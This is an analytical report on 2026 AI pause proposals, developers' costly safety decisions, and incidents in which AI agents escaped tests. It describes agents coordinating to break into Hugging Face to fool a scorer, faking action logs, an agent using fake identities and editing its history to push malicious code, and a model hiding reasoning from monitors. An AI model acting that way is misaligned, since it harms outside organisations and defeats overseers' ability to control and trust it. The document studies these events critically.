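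The report is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many employees hold each view. The most worried employees may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Still, they have seen models that almost nobody outside the companies can examine. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Casar as saying the public deserves to hear from them directly. Sworn testimony would help if it established which tests the models had failed, how often, and what the companies did next. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the new year.

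### Halting and slowing

A data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes two very different calls for a "pause". The open letter that Musk signed in March 2023 asked companies to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called for a government moratorium if the companies refused. It said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. A later statement backed by Hinton and Bengio called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely.

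The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. The pause proposed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is meant to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. American officials would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

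| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement backed by Hinton and Bengio | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus on safety |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and, for a time, other advanced AI | Superintelligence never; other advanced AI once federal rules and reviews were in place |
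| Lifland | AI research and development | Slowly, if talks with China failed |
| Amodei | Only models that failed to meet set requirements | When the developer met them |

Sanders rejects Amodei's approach, arguing that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. The comparison depends on everyone knowing where the cliff is and on the road leading nowhere else. Amodei thinks careful developers can steer around the cliff if they have time. Lifland would also let development continue under some conditions, so he and Amodei mostly disagree about what should happen first and how much time safety requires.

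### Amodei's three reasons

In his November essay, Amodei called a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. These reasons are easier to judge against a hypothetical halt that covers every country and company and that inspectors can verify.

His point about rivals would then no longer apply, because nobody could overtake a company that stopped if everyone else had stopped too. It remains a serious objection to a halt by Anthropic or the United States alone, and how serious depends on China's likely response. It is also a reason to doubt that a global halt could ever happen. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei thinks any agreement with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret violations. Inspectors could look for large data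 centres, but a small team working on better training methods would be much harder to find.

Several executives have suggested that their main obstacle to pausing is that others might not. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. But Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if it bound everyone.

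If so, the lost benefits may be his reason, since they would count against a universal halt as much as against any other. How much they matter depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose AI would prevent 20 million deaths from disease each year once it was good enough, and a halt delayed this by five years. The delay would result in 100 million more deaths from disease. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average. A 20-year halt would result in 400 million more deaths from disease, and would have to lower the chance of extinction by five points to make up for them.

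These invented figures leave out future generations, the economic gains from AI and the value of the models people already have. But they help explain why someone who takes a 10 per cent risk seriously could accept a pause of several years and still reject a permanent ban, since the harm from a ban would keep growing. The argument from consent is also harder to make, because patients who died waiting for a cure would not have agreed to the halt either.

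Amodei's claim that safe development is possible would count against a universal halt only if he means it is possible soon. If safe methods are 15 years away, the claim is a reason to wait for them. It would still count against the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, which has no exception for a superintelligence that scientists had learned to control.

Lifland thinks researchers will need many years, even with AI's help, to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He says the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, though Amodei does not say so outright. In September, Amodei hoped that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Neither man can prove his estimate, but a wrong estimate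 would do less damage under Lifland's plan than under Amodei's, provided that other countries also stopped.

### What would make Anthropic stop

As Mowshowitz noticed, Amodei has not said what evidence would trigger his promise to stop. The companies have made more definite promises before. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could not operate their systems safely. Sanders' office said in early September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these words. Since then, OpenAI has paused some of its work and Anthropic has delayed training its next model, but both measures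 were temporary.

A promise to stop that outsiders could check would specify a test, the result that would trigger a stop, and who judges that result. For example, Anthropic might promise to stop training more capable models if its embedded evaluators caught a model hiding its reasoning in more than one of every 1,000 monitored runs, and not to resume until those evaluators had confirmed that the problem was fixed. The company could argue about the right number, but it could not quietly decide that the condition had never been met.

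Even that rule would fail against a model that could hide its reasoning from the evaluators, because their count would fall to zero just when the danger was greatest. Anthropic would do better to require positive evidence of safety before each advance and to treat an unclear result as a reason to stop. Amodei already wants the law to demand such evidence at set capability thresholds, and he could apply the same standard to his own promise without waiting for Congress.

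## Does the behaviour of AI agents support the warnings?

Amodei and advocates of a halt cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a sign of danger, while LeCun blames a leaky test. Outside investigators have since reviewed the agents' messages and written reasoning, and their findings settle part of the disagreement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other, which ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, or "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from one another. It had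 switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI disclosed that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events, analysing about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They found that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task worked out how to leave notes for other agents in a shared software service, and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July,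 roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon discovered how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that they would also be checked on how they had obtained it, and failed for cheating. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this second check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

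That search led them to Hugging Face, to look for clues about the scoring. One agent found a way in on 11 July, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

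Working as a group made the agents more capable. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time.

### What the agents were after

The transcripts include the reasoning that each agent wrote as it worked. The investigators had AI agents sort the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Most had more than one motive: 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts, 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 aimed to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail.

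On this evidence, the agents were using forbidden means to reach the goal OpenAI had given them, a passing score, rather than seeking power for its own sake. One of the main organising agents treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the machines that ran the test, and apparently stopped pursuing it when other agents found no connection. An agent that valued access in itself would have had reason to continue. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

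The difference is less reassuring than it sounds, because credentials and access help with almost any task, so an agent can accumulate power without valuing it. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample were already interested in credentials and access for general use. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whatever the motive.

LeCun is right that the test environment leaked, but wrong that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, which it considered social engineering. But ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three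 to six that considered it.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact confidential information. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These limits cast more doubt on the count of motives than on the main events, which OpenAI and Hugging Face also documented.

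### Missed warnings

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. Agents had left one another notes in the same service in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using such a message board, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. After finding that someone had gained administrator control of it, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day.

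OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. That same day, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts this among the "significant loss of control events" that are already happening, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*.

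OpenAI could still shut the test down, and did so within about a day of the alert, so the incident was not a full loss of control. But for 11 days it could not stop the agents because it did not know what they were doing. The incident is good evidence that a developer can lose track of its agents, but much weaker evidence that agents can defeat a developer's attempts to stop them.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own findings suggest the behaviour was less exceptional. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and some of it earned rewards. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and much of their commercial value comes from being able to work for long periods without supervision.

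OpenAI also points out that its products have safeguards that the tested models lacked. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its products. A test without safeguards measures what a model tends to do when little restrains it, rather than the risk to someone using the finished product. But Hugging Face was not using the product, and as long as developers test their strongest models without safeguards, outsiders are exposed to the unprotected version whenever containment fails.

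The safeguards on released models hindered Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the company analysed the attack with a Chinese model after running into the guardrails on American models.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

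In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute considered this its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

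AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. OpenAI says the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

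AISI cannot say whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real, though they would have harmed the maintainer just as much if they had worked.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a later test of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in which the institute simulated the maintainers as well. With the hacking filters off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

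The two models rank the other way round in OpenAI's own test, which is based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident. The models are given difficult or impossible tasks and checked for whether they go beyond the permitted targets. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test and behaviour measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison model |
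|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking evaluations: attempts to cheat | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI's runs with live internet: unsanctioned actions against outsiders | 3% (1 of 35 runs) | Mythos 5, 21% (9 of 43 runs) |
| AISI's simulated maintainers: completed attacks | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| OpenAI's difficult or impossible tasks: exceeding permitted targets | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

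Sol's rate of misbehaviour ranges from 3 to 48 per cent, depending on the test and on what the testers counted, so no single figure can represent how likely a model is to misbehave. A developer that published only its most flattering result could mislead people without saying anything false. The 21 per cent rate for Mythos 5 is especially uncertain because the runs were not independent: later agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online.

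Astra's results may contradict each other because OpenAI tested for a failure it already knew about and could have trained Astra to avoid, whereas AISI presented a different situation. AISI also counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate could partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. That skill would still matter for safety, because a clumsy attack is easier to stop.

In another simulation that Socket describes, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra bypassed a safeguard on a live system. Astra's rate is low, about one task in 1,600, but at that rate a million tasks a day would produce more than 600 serious flags.

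### Other breaches

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from tests and reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests since April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These breaches suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, though Amodei describes the other incidents as less severe than the one at Hugging Face.

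In October, Trajectory Labs, a company outside Google, ran agents apparently based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the mathematics test. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that when researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and returned to the real one. Epoch could not confirm which model the agents were using.

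The behaviour of agents ordered never to give up is poor evidence of how agents behave under ordinary instructions. Still, the return to the real site suggests that at least some of these agents could tell the real site from the copy and attacked the real one anyway. AISI could not establish that about its own agents.

An OpenAI agent read non-public files on an internal Australian government server and wrote files to it, which led to a forensic investigation, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

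On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The agent wrote them after a reset of its context, the working memory that holds its instructions and recent steps. The incident doesn't fit the usual pattern of an agent cheating to finish a hard task. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects but isn't sure that the behaviour was a side effect of safety training to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

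### How much is still unknown

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 alleged incidents. Most of the intrusions OpenAI had reported to affected organisations had not previously been public, according to Inc. Russia. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) describes the state's claim that the company missed warnings before the July attack. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says all major developers face similar risks.

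Parekh cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. An episode can be far less serious than a break-in, so this figure can't be compared directly with California's 80. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers by July, including cases in which agents faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

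Disclosures like these show that a behaviour occurs but not how often, because the companies don't publish how many comparable runs there were. A developer that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly, so a company with nothing to report may have well-behaved agents or may have missed the incidents.

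Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools. The order of events in July makes this doubtful, since Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. AISI, a government institute with no model to sell, disclosed its incident and admitted its own mistakes.

Evidence that agents seek power for its own sake remains scarce. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary, METR reported in May 2026 that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in ordinary use. METR's report predates the July incidents, but the motives that Wijk and colleagues found don't contradict it.

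### The forecasts

The executives have described current agents more accurately than they have predicted dates. In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. This suggests that even Anthropic, which should be one of the fastest adopters, missed both dates. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so dismissing the forecast as hype would have been a bigger mistake than Amodei's.

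The evidence so far supports Hassabis's description of the agent incidents as early warning shots. Agents have broken rules that they could state, coordinated by the hundreds and lied to people, and their developers have sometimes found out late. His forecast that major incidents could come as early as 2027 remains unresolved, as does the larger claim that people will be unable to stop such agents. At both OpenAI and AISI, the agents stopped when the people in charge shut the tests down.

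Amodei's botnet forecast is the most specific attempt to connect the present danger to the future one. He made it in September 2026 for six to 12 months ahead, so nobody can judge it before about March to September 2027. If no such botnet appears by then, that would not prove him wrong, because he predicted what a swarm could do if it were as misaligned as the July agents and more capable, and developers might prevent that combination.

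Several details of the July attack make his fear more plausible. The agents found previously unknown flaws and spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator control using access keys that earlier agents had left behind, which shows that the access a swarm gains can remain usable after its agents stop running.

The agents still ran on OpenAI's computers, however, and the attack faded when most of the agents stopped. A lasting botnet would have to keep working after its developer switched everything off. Hijacking many ordinary computers might not be enough, because most lack the specialised hardware a frontier model needs. The agents would have to capture suitable data centres or leave behind simpler programs that could spread without them. They would also have to defeat many organisations' defences at once,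 and the July agents lost access to Hugging Face as soon as it revoked their credentials.

Technology outages in November 2026 led to speculation that this had already begun. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said an unnamed technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, but that he himself was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. Officials and companies traced them to ordinary causes, such as a router installation at the Federal Aviation Administration and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase. They reported no evidence of malicious activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

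Evaluators could test Amodei's forecast by releasing a group of agents into a sealed copy of a large network, shutting down the machines the agents started on, and measuring how much of the network they still controlled a week later. A large share would be strong evidence for his warning. If the agents lost everything at the first shutdown, that generation of models would seem not yet able to create the botnet.

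## Do the companies bear costs for the caution they urge?

OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model. Both companies describe these decisions as expensive. Giving up money or a lead is harder to fake than concern in an essay, so these decisions should be better evidence of what the executives believe. How much better depends on what a company without safety concerns would have done in the same position.

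### When caution is evidence

Economists call this kind of evidence costly signalling. Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a degree could convince employers that an applicant was able even if the course taught nothing useful. Studying is harder for less able people, so fewer of them find a degree worth the effort. If studying were equally hard for everyone, a degree would not be evidence of ability, no matter how much work it took.

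Suppose a pause would cost a developer $2 billion in lost sales but prevent an escape that would cost it $30 billion. An executive who puts the chance of an escape at 10 per cent expects the pause to save $3 billion and orders it, while one who puts the chance at 1 per cent expects it to save only $300 million and carries on. An outsider who sees the pause can therefore infer that the executive is worried.

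That inference fails if the pause appeals to investors and recruits enough to earn back $1.8 billion, because its net cost is then only $200 million and the unworried executive would order it too. It also fails if a model has just escaped, because even the unworried executive may put the chance of another escape at 10 per cent until engineers have repaired the fault. A pause after an escape is therefore weaker evidence that an executive believes the warnings than one that no incident prompted.

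### A game with two developers

How much a company loses by being cautious also depends on what its rivals do. In a hypothetical game, two developers each choose to pace or to race, and each gets a score that counts both profit and safety. Each scores 4 if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and its rival scores 1. The table shows one company's score in this game and in two variations.

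| Version | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pace 4, race 5 | Pace 1, race 2 |
| Penalty of 2 for racing | Pace 4, race 3 | Pace 1, race 0 |
| Lone racer gets only 3 | Pace 4, race 3 | Pace 1, race 2 |

In the original game, a company scores one point more by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both paced. Trust doesn't help, because even a company that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing.

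A penalty of 2 reverses this, making pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator always caught the offender. But a law needs inspectors as much as a voluntary agreement does, because if the regulator caught a racing company only 40 per cent of the time, a penalty of 2 would average 0.8 and racing would again be the better choice.

The last version has no penalty, but racing alone is less rewarding, perhaps because the racer's models cause accidents that it has to pay for, or because its rival notices quickly and catches up. Each company then wants to do whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better when *p* is above one half. Evaluators who could confirm that the rival was pacing might be enough to get each company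 to pace.

Trust is harder to build when more companies are involved. Suppose a frontier developer has four serious rivals, any one of which could break the bargain by racing. The developer needs better than even odds that all four will pace. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to pace, it must believe that each is more than 84 per cent likely to do so.

OpenAI's call for shared standards makes most sense in the last version, because a common measure with reliable checks would let each developer see whether its rivals were pacing. Sacks also seems to think a lone racer gains little, since he says customers and courts already punish carelessness. Amodei's demand for binding law fits the original game better. The companies may also move from one game to the other. If AI that improves AI turns a small lead into a large one, racing alone becomes more rewarding, and an agreement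 that held in 2026 could collapse when it was most needed.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the related work, and other developers hear about it and pause similar work. Everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. This protects the company that finds the problem from falling behind, but a developer that expected to gain by racing could hide its test results. Altman raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September 2026 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

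### A promise dropped and a contract refused

The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's 2023 pledge to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

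A company in the original game would want this change, because pacing alone gives the worst result. A company with a big lead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. But the leading American developers are so close together that the condition for pausing may seldom hold, and the policy restrains Anthropic least when the race is closest. The episode is also a reason to discount promises generally, since a company that promises to pause gives up nothing until it has to keep the promise. The same is true of OpenAI's statement in November, reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

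In the same week, Anthropic accepted a loss it could have avoided. It had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them.

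Amodei refused in a public statement the day before the deadline, arguing in part that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had reserved for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which it said ruled out the same two uses.

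Anthropic sued in March and told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different law. Both rulings were interim. Despite the dispute, Anthropic signed the Accord with Trump in September.

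No incident forced Anthropic to refuse, and it could have kept the business by agreeing. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that its leaders will lose money for a principle, but weaker evidence that they fear losing control of AI. The danger of mass surveillance comes from people misusing a model that follows instructions, and only the objection to autonomous weapons depended on how models behave.

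### OpenAI's pauses

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes OpenAI's first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

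Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also stopped its strongest models from working in its research clusters on any task that let them run code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed these tasks one by one before restarting them. The company says the stronger security brought great cost and delays to its research.

Part of the cost is permanent. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers, which the company says it will not pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a likely violation is serious enough, staff are expected to pause the work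 unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even a company unworried about AI risk would want such monitoring, since in July OpenAI's agents had been active for 11 days before anyone noticed.

The attack largely forced this pause, since any developer whose test environment had failed so publicly would have had to repair it, if only to avoid lawsuits. The caution over Astra was more voluntary, because the company's own test results prompted it, rather than harm Astra had done.

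Not all research at OpenAI slowed. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra six days later.

The September pause was broader. After an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a real competitive cost. An incident forced this pause too, but if OpenAI had wanted only to limit the damage, it could have stopped just that training run.

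OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. Siddiqui notes that by 11 September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. Chips that aren't training models can often serve customers instead, which would make a pause less damaging to the company than it looks. It is therefore hard to estimate from outside how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, though the shortage doesn't mean that OpenAI paused to free up chips.

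OpenAI chose more deliberately to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the release on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell from October, although no outsider had caught this model doing harm.

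An unworried company might have made the same decision, because a model that exceeds its instructions can delete a customer's files or attack somebody's server, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for such behaviour. The sacrifice also lasted less than two months, since OpenAI had released the newer Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, as thezvi mentions in a weekly roundup. The decision shows that researchers' objections can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would give up a model that was safe to sell but dangerous to build on.

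### Anthropic's delay

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it had also paused some of its riskier training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called it the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Anthropic had also halted hacking tests by outside partners. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that these partners work with models with reduced safeguards, and sets stricter rules for the tests. Anthropic took these measures after its models had breached three organisations, so they are no better evidence that it believes its own warnings than OpenAI's first pause was for OpenAI.

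The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and he said no specific incident prompted the delay. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead.

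However, the delay covers the first stage of training for one model, and METR's November review found three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But it suggests that a pause in general release keeps the strongest models from customers while Anthropic's researchers keep using them.

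Six weeks is also short compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR estimates that in 12 months the company made about two years of progress at its earlier pace. Even if all its progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about 12 weeks of progress at that earlier pace, less than a quarter of the extra year it gained.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The original game could explain the difference, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a law would make them wait too. But a company unwilling to give up much for safety would behave the same way. Anthropic could distinguish itself from such a company by committing to a longer wait that took effect as soon as OpenAI and Google adopted it, since it would then be bound to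 the delay without having to wait alone.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term. He adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. Circumstances may have forced the November delay, because a company that has just discovered weaknesses in its security may need to fix them before it trains a more valuable model. Evaluators inside the company are in the best position to find out whether they did.

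### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was removed.

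Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels, and METR is at the highest. At the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

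These terms are more generous than the companies first wanted. According to CNA, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Their worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because a competitor may be able to learn how to build a model from the same facts that show how dangerous it is. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

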